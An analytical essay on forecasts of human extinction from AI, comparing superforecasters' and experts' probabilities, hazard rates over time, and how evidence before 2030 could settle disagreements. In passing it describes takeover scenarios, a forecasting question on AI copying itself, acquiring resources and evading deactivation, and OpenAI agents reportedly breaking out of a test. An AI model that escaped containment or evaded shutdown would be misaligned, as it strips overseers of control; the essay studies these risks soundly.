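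The simplest assumption is that the hazard never changes. Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now*, estimates a constant risk of about 0.2% a year for the coming century. He uses the doomsday argument, which treats each of us as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live and uses the number born so far to estimate how many are likely to follow. At 0.2% a year, the cumulative risk would be about 0.8% by the end of 2030 and 14% by 2100. The argument uses no information about technology, so it gives no reason to treat one decade as more dangerous than another.

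The XPT forecasters did have such grounds. When they finished, the 2030 deadline was a little over eight years away and the 2100 deadline was 78 years away. The table shows what their 2030 forecasts would be if the hazard were constant and their 2100 medians were correct.

| | Median for 2030 | Constant hazard would give | Second ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, extinction from natural causes | 0.0004% | 0.00045% | 1.1 |
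| Superforecasters, nuclear catastrophe | 0.5% | 0.43% | 0.9 |
| Superforecasters, nuclear extinction | 0.001% | 0.008% | 8 |
| Superforecasters, AI catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.22% | 22 |
| AI experts, extinction from AI | 0.02% | 0.32% | 16 |
| Superforecasters, extinction from AI | 0.0001% | 0.04% | 400 |

An asteroid strike or supervolcanic eruption is no more likely in 2090 than in 2029, and the superforecasters' medians for natural causes fit a constant yearly risk almost exactly. So the low AI figures for 2030 don't come from a general habit of underestimating risk over short periods. Nuclear extinction is a partial exception, which suggests that something besides the arrival of new technology can lower a near-term figure. However, ratios between numbers this small are unreliable.

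Dividing the risk in each period by its length gives the average yearly hazard of extinction from AI:

| | Up to 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.000012% | 0.0015% | 0.007% |
| AI experts | 0.0024% | 0.054% | 0.039% |

Both groups' figures imply a hazard that starts low and rises after 2030, by a factor of about 120 for superforecasters and 22 for experts. After 2050, the superforecasters' hazard keeps rising while the experts' falls a little, as it would if the experts expected the most dangerous years to be over by then.

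These hazards come from group medians, which need not fit together the way one person's beliefs do. For example, one forecaster might see a 0.5% risk, all of it before 2030, another a 1% risk, all of it between 2031 and 2050, and a third a 3% risk, all of it after 2050. Their medians would be zero for 2030, 0.5% for 2050 and 1% for 2100. Read as one person's view, these medians would mean that there is no risk before 2030 and that the risk is split equally between the two later periods, which none of the three believes.

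The medians don't fit a constant hazard, so at least some forecasters did not assume one. If all of them had, the same people would have been in the middle at every date, and the medians would have fitted a constant hazard too.

### Arrival and delay

The usual reason for expecting a rising hazard is that today's AI can't kill everyone and some later AI might. On this view, the hazard is practically zero until AI of sufficient capability exists, and the risk then falls mostly in some period afterwards. The probability splits into two factors:

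P(extinction by T) = P(arrival by T) × P(extinction by T, given arrival by T)

The second factor depends on how much time is left between arrival and the deadline. Take someone who gives a 50% chance to arrival by the end of 2028 and only 0.1% to extinction by the end of 2030. If the AI has arrived by 2028, that person must think the chance of everyone being dead by the end of 2030 is at most 0.1% ÷ 50%, or 0.2%. (It could be lower, because part of the 0.1% might come from AI that arrives in 2029 or 2030.)

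The same person may still be very worried. If they see a 30% chance of extinction within twenty years of arrival, their figure for 2048 must be at least 15%. The 0.1% then reflects their belief that killing everyone would take longer than two years.

How soon AI could cause extinction depends on what has to happen first. *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi's review of recent forecasts, lists possible milestones, including an AI with particular capabilities, the point of no return, a visible AI takeover, and the physical death of every human. A forecast for one is often mistaken for a forecast of another. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicts when AI will be able to replace researchers. Eli Lifland has also said he is very worried that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee complained in reply that some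 people use "no longer in control" as a euphemism for extinction, while others mean gradual disempowerment. Humanity could lose control in 2027 and eight billion people could still be alive in 2031.

The best-known detailed scenario is *AI 2027*, a 2025 story by the same forecasting group. In one ending, AI automates programming in 2027 and wipes out humanity about three years later, by mid-2030, to make room for solar panels and data centres, as tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa* recounts. A one-year delay at any step would push extinction past a 2030 deadline.

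There are arguments for both longer and shorter delays. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk management specialist quoted by tportal, says that AI would need many more practical skills to cope with the real world's complexity, and that society's enormous inertia slows sweeping change. Those who expect a short delay think AI researchers would quickly build much better AI, which could then solve the practical problems itself. That would speed up the step from a capable system to a far more capable one, but it has less bearing on how long it would take to reach people in the Sahara.

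### When forecasters expect arrival

Arrival forecasts changed a lot in November 2026. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project calculated from these figures that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

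| Forecast | Milestone | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human team without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Zvi, November 2026 | AI researchers, as in the first row | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that artificial general intelligence exists | 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 |

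The last row combines two of the medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's report on LEAP's eighth wave. The first is an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100. The second is the timing if it does, with a 25% chance of agreement by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

Some of the difference comes from the milestones. LEAP required AI to outperform nine in ten professionals at nearly all their desk work for no more than five times the cost of human labour, and it required a majority of panelists to agree that this had happened. That could come years after an AI company stops needing its researchers. But LEAP's experts also seem to have underestimated the pace of progress. They expected the best AI at the end of 2026 to complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, and before the survey closed in May, a model had already reached 3.1 hours.

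The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions before. After *AI 2027*, the group moved its expected date for fully autonomous programming later, to the early 2030s. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the date earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, changed his estimate for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's November forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Someone who accepts 50% on that assumption, but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would prevent arrival in time, should use 0.7 × 50%, or 35%.

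*I was seriously wrong* (Croxton, 2026) reported the new forecasts under a headline about superintelligent AI possibly arriving next year. That headline concerns only the first factor in the formula.

### How far should the 2030 figure move?

Suppose someone thinks that extinction follows the arrival of sufficiently capable AI in 20% of cases, always after the same delay. Before the November news, they give such AI a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2028 and 30% by the end of 2029. Afterwards, they raise those chances to 50%, 65% and 75%. These numbers are invented, but the AI Futures Project made the same kind of shift.

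| Delay | Arrival needed by the end of | Extinction by 2030, before | Extinction by 2030, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2029 | 6% | 15% |
| 2 years | 2028 | 4% | 13% |
| 3 years | 2027 | 2% | 10% |
| 5 years | 2025 | 0% | 0% |

If the delay between AI's arrival and extinction is up to three years, the new arrival forecasts raise the 2030 figure by a factor of between 2.5 and 5. The factor grows with the delay because a longer delay makes the figure depend on the earliest arrivals, whose probability rose most in proportion. With a five-year delay, AI would have had to arrive by the end of 2025 to cause extinction by the end of 2030. Somebody who expects that delay can therefore accept every new arrival forecast and leave their 2030 figure near zero, though they should still raise their figure for 2036.

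The figure for 2100 would barely change. If this person already thought capable AI was 90% likely to arrive in time for extinction by 2100, news about its arrival could raise their figure for 2100 from 18% to at most 20%.

News of early arrival may also change the 20% itself. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers, and having less time to prepare makes this worse. Raising the 20% to 30% would multiply the century figure and every non-zero figure in the last column by 1.5.

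The Forecasting Research Institute uses AI models as forecasters, and their answers give some idea of how real forecasts vary with the time horizon and with AI progress. In September the models gave an AI catastrophe a 0.01% chance within twelve months and a 0.47% chance by the end of 2030, so the average yearly risk was about 14 times as high after the first year as during it. The institute also had each model assume that AI capabilities in March 2027 would reach a level the model had given a one-in-four chance of being met or exceeded. The models' forecasts for 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which is a modest increase, but the assumed progress was only mildly surprising.

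### Do LEAP's figures fit together?

The LEAP experts' median probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2030 are 0.08% under slow progress, 1% under rapid progress and 0.3% overall. If these were the only two scenarios, the medians would imply a probability of about 24% for rapid progress, which is the upper limit calculated earlier.

The later deadlines provide another test, because the weight describes progress up to 2030 and should be the same for every deadline. The 2050 medians (1%, 5% and 2% overall) give a weight of 25%, which matches well, but the 2100 medians (2%, 10% and 5% overall) give about 38%, which doesn't match.

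Adding the middle scenario removes the conflict. Suppose a person puts 10% on rapid progress, 50% on moderate and 40% on slow. To match the overall medians, they would need to put the probability of a catastrophe under moderate progress at about 0.34% by 2030, 2.2% by 2050 and 6.4% by 2100. Each of these numbers lies between the slow and rapid figures for its date, so one person could believe all of them.

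A weight of 10% also fits LEAP's timelines better than 24% does. Apart from cost, the rapid scenario requires more by 2030 than LEAP's definition of artificial general intelligence does, because it includes physical tasks. Yet the experts gave artificial general intelligence only about a 20% chance by 2039. Someone could give 24% to the rapid scenario and 20% to the panel agreeing that artificial general intelligence had arrived only if they expected the panel to be very slow to recognise it, or the AI to be very expensive.

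The medians also yield yearly hazards for an AI catastrophe:

| | Mid-2026 to 2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, overall | 0.066% | 0.086% | 0.062% |
| Experts, slow progress | 0.018% | 0.046% | 0.020% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Superforecasters, overall | 0.022% | 0.039% | 0.031% |

The conditional rows are consistent with the arrival model. The hazard under rapid progress is high from the start and halves after 2050, while under slow progress it is low until 2030 and then more than doubles.

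In the overall rows, the annual hazard varies much less over time than it did in 2022. The superforecasters' hazards after 2030 are almost the same as those XPT's medians implied for a catastrophe (0.036% and then 0.028% a year), but their hazard before 2030 is about 18 times XPT's. This could mean that superforecasters now think AI capable of a catastrophe is here or close. However, the two groups had different members, and people with no view about timing might also spread the risk evenly.

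LEAP's figures can also show how much of the experts' disagreement with Hubinger is about when very capable AI will arrive. If the experts became certain of rapid progress and changed nothing else, their median probability of a catastrophe by 2030 would rise to 1%. Extending that to September 2036 at the hazard rate for 2031–2050 would bring it to about 2%. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone by then at more than 10%. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 30% chance that an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, would kill at least 95% of humanity, which would reduce the 2% to well under 1%. So even with complete agreement about arrival, the estimates would differ more than tenfold because of disagreement about what very capable AI would do and how fast.

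### XPT's figures if AGI arrives by 2070

In XPT's follow-up survey, participants assumed in one question that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070, and in another that "transformative AI" had, meaning a year in which the world economy grows to at least 15% above its previous peak. Hadshar gives the medians for those who replied, 78 superforecasters and a little over 20 experts:

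| Extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2100, no condition | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| By 2200, if AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |
| By 2100, if transformative AI by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| By 2200, if transformative AI by 2070 | 3% | 5% |

A single person who held the superforecasters' first two views could give AGI at most a 22.5% chance of arriving by 2070, because a higher chance would raise the unconditional figure above 0.225%. For the experts, the limit is 33%. Assuming that AGI arrives only narrows the difference between the groups from ninefold to sixfold, so here too, most of the disagreement is about what happens after it arrives.

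The two groups also seem to expect different delays. Moving the deadline from 2100 to 2200 triples the superforecasters' figure, so two thirds of the risk they see comes at least thirty years after AGI. The experts' figure rises only from 6% to 7%. If AGI arrived tomorrow, a person with the superforecasters' view of the delay could keep a very low figure for 2030, while one with the experts' view would have more reason to raise it. (The experts' delay could still be twenty years, which would leave 2030 safe.)

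However, the question as Hadshar quotes it is about "the probability of human extinction" and doesn't specify a cause. In the main tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was also 1%. If they took the follow-up question to cover all causes, the assumption of AGI might have raised their estimate very little, and nuclear weapons or disease could account for some of the increase up to 2200.

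### When would the last person die?

In Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022), forecasters estimate when the last human would die in that case. In early 2025, its 66 forecasters put a quarter of the probability before November 2032, half before March 2046 and three quarters before January 2101. By November 2025 it had 71 forecasters and the quartiles were July 2033, July 2046 and 2084, according to the page of jzima's older question on extinction from any cause.

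Combining these dates with an overall chance of extinction gives the probability of extinction by each date. Someone who gives AI a 5% chance of killing everyone before 2300 and accepts the newer dates must put the chance that everyone is dead by July 2033 at 1.25% or more (5% × 25%). That is far above the tournament's medians. Extending the XPT hazards from 2030 to July 2033 gives about 0.16% for the experts and 0.004% for the superforecasters.

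Most of this difference comes from timing, since the 5% is similar to the XPT experts' 3% by 2100. On the Metaculus dates, between a quarter and a third of this century's risk comes before mid-2033, compared with about a twentieth for XPT's experts and a hundredth for its superforecasters.

That might be because Metaculus users had seen three more years of AI progress, or it might be chance, because the numbers depend on so few people. In January 2025, 61 forecasters had answered the Metaculus question, and their median was November 2050. By the time five more had joined, the median had moved forward by more than four years and the upper quartile by about ten. Nobody can be scored on this question either, because its condition fails if humanity survives to 2300, so the answers are best treated as a small survey.

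Another question gives a clue about delay. In October 2025, 164 forecasters on Metaculus expected an AI catastrophe, if there is one this century, in about April 2036, and the median date for the last death was February 2046, ten years later. The gap is only a rough measure of how long the killing takes, because the later date is only for cases that end in extinction, while the earlier one also covers disasters that most people survive. But will_aldred's question about extinction within five years of AGI supports nearly the opposite conclusion. Its 2% forecast equals the one for AI cutting the population below 5,000 at any time before 2100, which leaves little probability for extinction more than five years after AGI.

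### Two common errors

A low probability of extinction by 2030 doesn't imply a low one by 2100, though it is easily misread that way. Suppose two people both say 0.1% for 2030. One expects sufficiently capable AI in the 2040s, with a small chance of it coming much sooner, and thinks it has about a 50% chance of killing everyone. The other expects it next year and thinks it is very unlikely to kill anyone. The first might say 45% for 2100 and the second 0.2%.

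The probability given for a period of fixed length can also rise without anyone changing their mind. XPT's experts gave 0.02% for the eight years to 2030. If they still held the same views in January 2031, they would give about 0.4% for the next eight years, because the years they considered low-risk would have passed.

The opposite error is to divide a figure for the century evenly across its years. Doing this to the XPT experts' 3% gives a risk by 2030 that is sixteen times their own estimate. Dividing evenly can also make a near-term risk look too small. Spreading the 5% in the Metaculus example evenly over the years to 2300 puts only about 0.14% before July 2033, a ninth of the 1.25% that the forecasters' own dates imply.

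## Can anything before 2030 show whose figure is better?

Forecasters who disagree about the probability of extinction by 2030 can't settle the matter by waiting, because survival is only about 1.1 times as likely under a forecast of one in a million as under a forecast of 10%. XPT's two groups were much closer than that, with the superforecasters giving survival a probability of 99.9999% and the AI experts 99.98%, so survival would favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.0002. Someone who had found the two groups equally credible should then give the superforecasters' figure a 50.005% chance of being the better one.

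The Brier score separates low forecasts just as weakly:

| Forecast of extinction by the deadline | Brier penalty if humanity survives | Factor by which survival favours one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.000000000001 | 1 |
| 0.02% | 0.00000004 | 1.0002 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 2 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 100 |

Survival does count against very high figures. Greg Colbourn borrowed €10,000 in a bet that the world would end before he had to repay it, and he put the chance of that at about half. If people are still here at the start of 2028, that will be evidence against his view by a factor of about two. But if a forecaster gives extinction a 10% chance each decade, people would have to survive for about 280 years before the evidence against that forecast reached 20 to 1.

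### Predictions that have always failed

The many past predictions of the end of the world have all been wrong, and people often cite this record in response to warnings of extinction. But nobody could have seen a different record, because a correct prediction would have left no survivors.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates this selection effect with a toy model of disasters such as asteroid impacts. Let P be the chance that a disaster happens and Q the chance that humanity survives it. Among the histories that still contain people, the share that include the disaster is

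PQ / (PQ + 1 − P).

If P is 20% and Q is 10%, the share is 2.4%. Survivors who judged the danger from their own past would therefore tend to underestimate it about eightfold. For extinction, Q is zero, so survivors find no cases in their past, however large P was.

Some people conclude that survival is no evidence. *How to Select Observers* (2020) warns that changing the assumptions can completely change observer selection effects, so anyone who invokes or dismisses them should state their assumptions. For the 2030 deadline, it seems reasonable to assume that the people looking back are alive now and could have died in between. They are like a patient who doesn't know whether an operation kills one person in ten or one in a million. Waking up is slight evidence for the safer operation, even though the patient could never have observed not waking up. The factor is 1.11 on that assumption and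 exactly 1 if survival is no evidence, so the choice makes little difference.

The choice of assumption matters more for the long record of failed prophecies. If fifty independent predictions had each had a 10% chance of coming true, humanity's chance of surviving them all would have been about 0.5%. Its survival is strong evidence against the prophets on the first assumption and no evidence on the second. Either way, the record is evidence about the prophets' reasons, and the failure of a prophecy based on a comet has little bearing on a forecast about AI.

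### How XPT's forecasters have done so far

Questions whose answers people live to see are a better test. By mid-2025, 38 of XPT's 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute compared the forecasts with the outcomes. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

| Probability given to what happened | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
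|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by a factor of 3.7. The two groups' Brier penalties on it differ by about 0.12, some three million times the difference that survival to 2030 will produce. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives 65, but that overstates the evidence because the outcomes largely reflect language models improving faster than expected. Together they provide little more evidence than a single question would.

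The experts were not more accurate overall. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the experts by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Across all 38 questions, the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

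Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules: assuming no change and extending the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The no-change rule would also give extinction a probability of zero even if it were about to happen, so a good score on events that didn't happen is weak evidence that someone can recognise a real danger.

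Superforecasters have not always been further off than experts about AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a contest that the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran in 2021, in which professional forecasters expected the best model to score 12.7% on the MATH benchmark by June 2022. Many considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. Their forecasts were much too low. They underestimated progress again in a follow-up contest for 2023, but the experts underestimated it by more.

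### Does short-run accuracy go with low or high risk estimates?

The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various long-run risks, and none was statistically significant. The results therefore don't show a shared view of extinction among the most accurate participants that might deserve extra weight.

The sample was large enough to rule out a strong link between accuracy and risk estimates in the tournament as a whole. With 169 participants, chance alone would produce correlations of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Among the 30 or so AI experts, that range widens to about 0.36, so even a fairly strong link could go undetected. Accuracy on 38 questions, only some of them about AI, is also a noisy measure of skill. If it correlated at 0.5 with a person's real skill, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk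 estimates would show up as 0.15. The result therefore doesn't support trusting either the low or the high figures on the grounds that better forecasters give them.

It does weaken one argument for the low figures, that the XPT participants with the best reciprocal scores tended to give them. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that these participants may understand their opponents' arguments best. But if skill at predicting peers were a good proxy for skill at predicting the world, we would expect the participants who predicted the world most accurately to give low estimates too, and so far they haven't tended to.

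Even with a clear link, near-term results might not be able to validate long-term forecasts before those forecasts resolve. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), a research agenda, listed whether they can as an open question.

### The search for questions that would change minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute asked eleven people sceptical of AI risk and eleven people concerned about it to find questions resolving by 2030 that would shift their estimates for 2100. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call this an adversarial collaboration in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Most of the concerned participants were AI safety researchers or generalist researchers who knew the subject.

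Both groups forecast existential catastrophe, defined as extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously rather than because of the sceptics' arguments.

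The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so their disagreement wasn't simply a misunderstanding. Such small movement isn't unusual in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in other such projects reported that someone had changed their mind, 24% reported no change and 41% gave a complicated answer.

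Participants and staff came up with about 250 candidate questions. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four. For each question, they estimated the probability of a yes and the probability of existential catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers could then calculate the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no, because the two estimates, weighted by the probabilities of yes and no, must average to the person's current estimate. Suppose Alice puts the probability of existential catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would raise her estimate to 28% if it did. Her estimate if it doesn't must then be about 15.7%, since 0.35 × 28% + 0.65 × 15.7% = 20%.

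The same rule limits how far any test can be expected to move a sceptic. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of it ever reaching 1%, because a higher chance would already put the estimate above 0.1%.

The best question for reducing disagreement was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can do three things: devise effective strategies for replicating themselves, acquire resources, and evade deactivation "in the wild". The sceptics' median probability for this was 1% and the concerned group's was 25%. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the pair of participants for whom the question had its median effect, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

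| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe, before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A yes answer would push Blake and Yael further apart. They can expect the gap between them to narrow only because both think a no is more likely, and the expected narrowing is about one percentage point, or 5% of the gap. Most of it would come from years passing without the danger Yael expects.

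The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would lower its estimate to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved theirs, while the median sceptic's estimate wouldn't change. The sceptics would raise their estimate to 1% if the median XPT superforecaster's estimate for extinction reached 5%. Six questions had no informational value for the median person in either group, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require testing of AI systems.

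These conditional forecasts may not be reliable. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on a question about AI causing two deadly incidents of increasing size, their median probability of existential catastrophe if the incidents occurred was 37%. When they spent an hour on it, the median was 17%. With more time, they went from treating the incidents as a reason to worry more to treating them as a reason to worry less.

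### What has resolved since

Most of the questions run until 2030 and can resolve earlier only if the answer is yes. METR does not appear to have announced all three findings. The OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in July 2026 did something related, but whether it would count depends on the wording. Evading deactivation could mean keeping spare copies on several cloud services, or something much harder, such as breaking into secure computing centres and staying there.

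The question about superforecasters would currently resolve to no. In June 2026, LEAP's superforecasters gave a 2.4% chance of an AI catastrophe (more than 10% of humanity dead within five years) by 2100, and extinction can't be more likely than that. LEAP's panel has different members from XPT's, though, and the sceptics would be waiting for a median of 5%.

Two questions about AI's abilities have probably come out as yes, or nearly so, depending on their exact terms. AI has solved open problems in mathematics, and an AI model has matched superforecasters on the institute's own forecasting benchmark. The sceptics had given the mathematics question a 20% chance of a yes and the concerned group only 10%, so worried people don't always expect faster progress. Participants said that either result would barely change their minds. A yes on mathematics would leave the sceptics' figure at 0.12%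 and the concerned group's at 20%, while a yes on forecasting would take them to 0.2% and 26%.

### Longer horizons and broader outcomes

The gap between the groups shrank much more when the institute changed the event or the deadline.

| Median probability | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 |
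| Any of several severe outcomes from AI by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 |
| Any of the same outcomes within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |

The severe outcomes were extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average wellbeing to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The concerned group expected them mostly before 2100, while the sceptics expected them to be spread over the next thousand years.

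Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon and how completely things go wrong. Both groups nevertheless thought AI would very probably exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected AI to struggle with physical work and a long tail of tasks that still needed people, and thought society might choose not to deploy it widely.

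### Do the misses on AI progress discredit the low figures?

One interpretation is that people who gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a mathematics Olympiad gold have shown that they don't understand AI, so nobody should trust their one-in-a-million estimate for extinction. Another is that solving mathematics problems is a separate matter from killing eight billion people, so a mistake about the first is only weak evidence that they are wrong about the second.

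XPT had a question that helps to separate the two. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Suppose AI could cause extinction by 2030 only if such AI had arrived by then. Dividing each group's extinction median by its arrival figure gives the chance of extinction by 2030 if it arrives:

- For superforecasters, 0.0001% ÷ 1% = 0.01%.
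- For experts, 0.02% ÷ 9% = about 0.2%.

These ratios of group medians are rough, but they suggest that a superforecaster who became certain of arrival, and changed nothing else, should raise the 2030 figure a hundredfold, to what is still only 0.01%. The gap between the groups would narrow from 200-fold to about 22-fold. The misses on AI progress therefore cast real doubt on the one-in-a-million figure but give little support to 10%.

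A stronger version of the first reading is that the misses came from an assumption that also lowers the second estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics relied on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. That assumption failed on AI benchmarks, but it would have helped forecasters on hydrogen and carbon capture. An AI would have to act in the physical world to kill everyone, so perhaps the record on those technologies is more relevant than the record on benchmarks.

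A survey of 421 people about AI in 2025 complicates that defence. The research group Epoch AI reports that the median forecasts were close on most benchmarks but far off on some real-world effects. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion, against a forecast of $16 billion. OpenAI also raised its rating of the risk that its models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, which respondents had given only a 30% chance. Most respondents already expected fast progress, and three quarters gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI. So AI's real-world effects can grow faster than even worried people expect. But respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later, which again gives no reason to prefer one side's long-run views.

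A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the adversarial collaboration argued that if a long argument for doom can't sway a group of smart people chosen for their forecasting record, that is a very strong sign that the argument isn't good enough. The superforecasters had little to lose by changing their minds, unlike people who have built their lives around AI risk. This is a fair reason for the concerned group to doubt itself, but the superforecasters earned their record mainly on short-range questions, and forecasters like them have repeatedly underestimated the pace of AI progress.

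XPT's next large batch of questions resolves in 2030, too late to help anyone choose between the figures for 2030. The batch includes the question about Bostrom, one on labour force participation and one on the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services. The institute leaves open how far a group that proves right about the AI of 2030 should be trusted about 2100.
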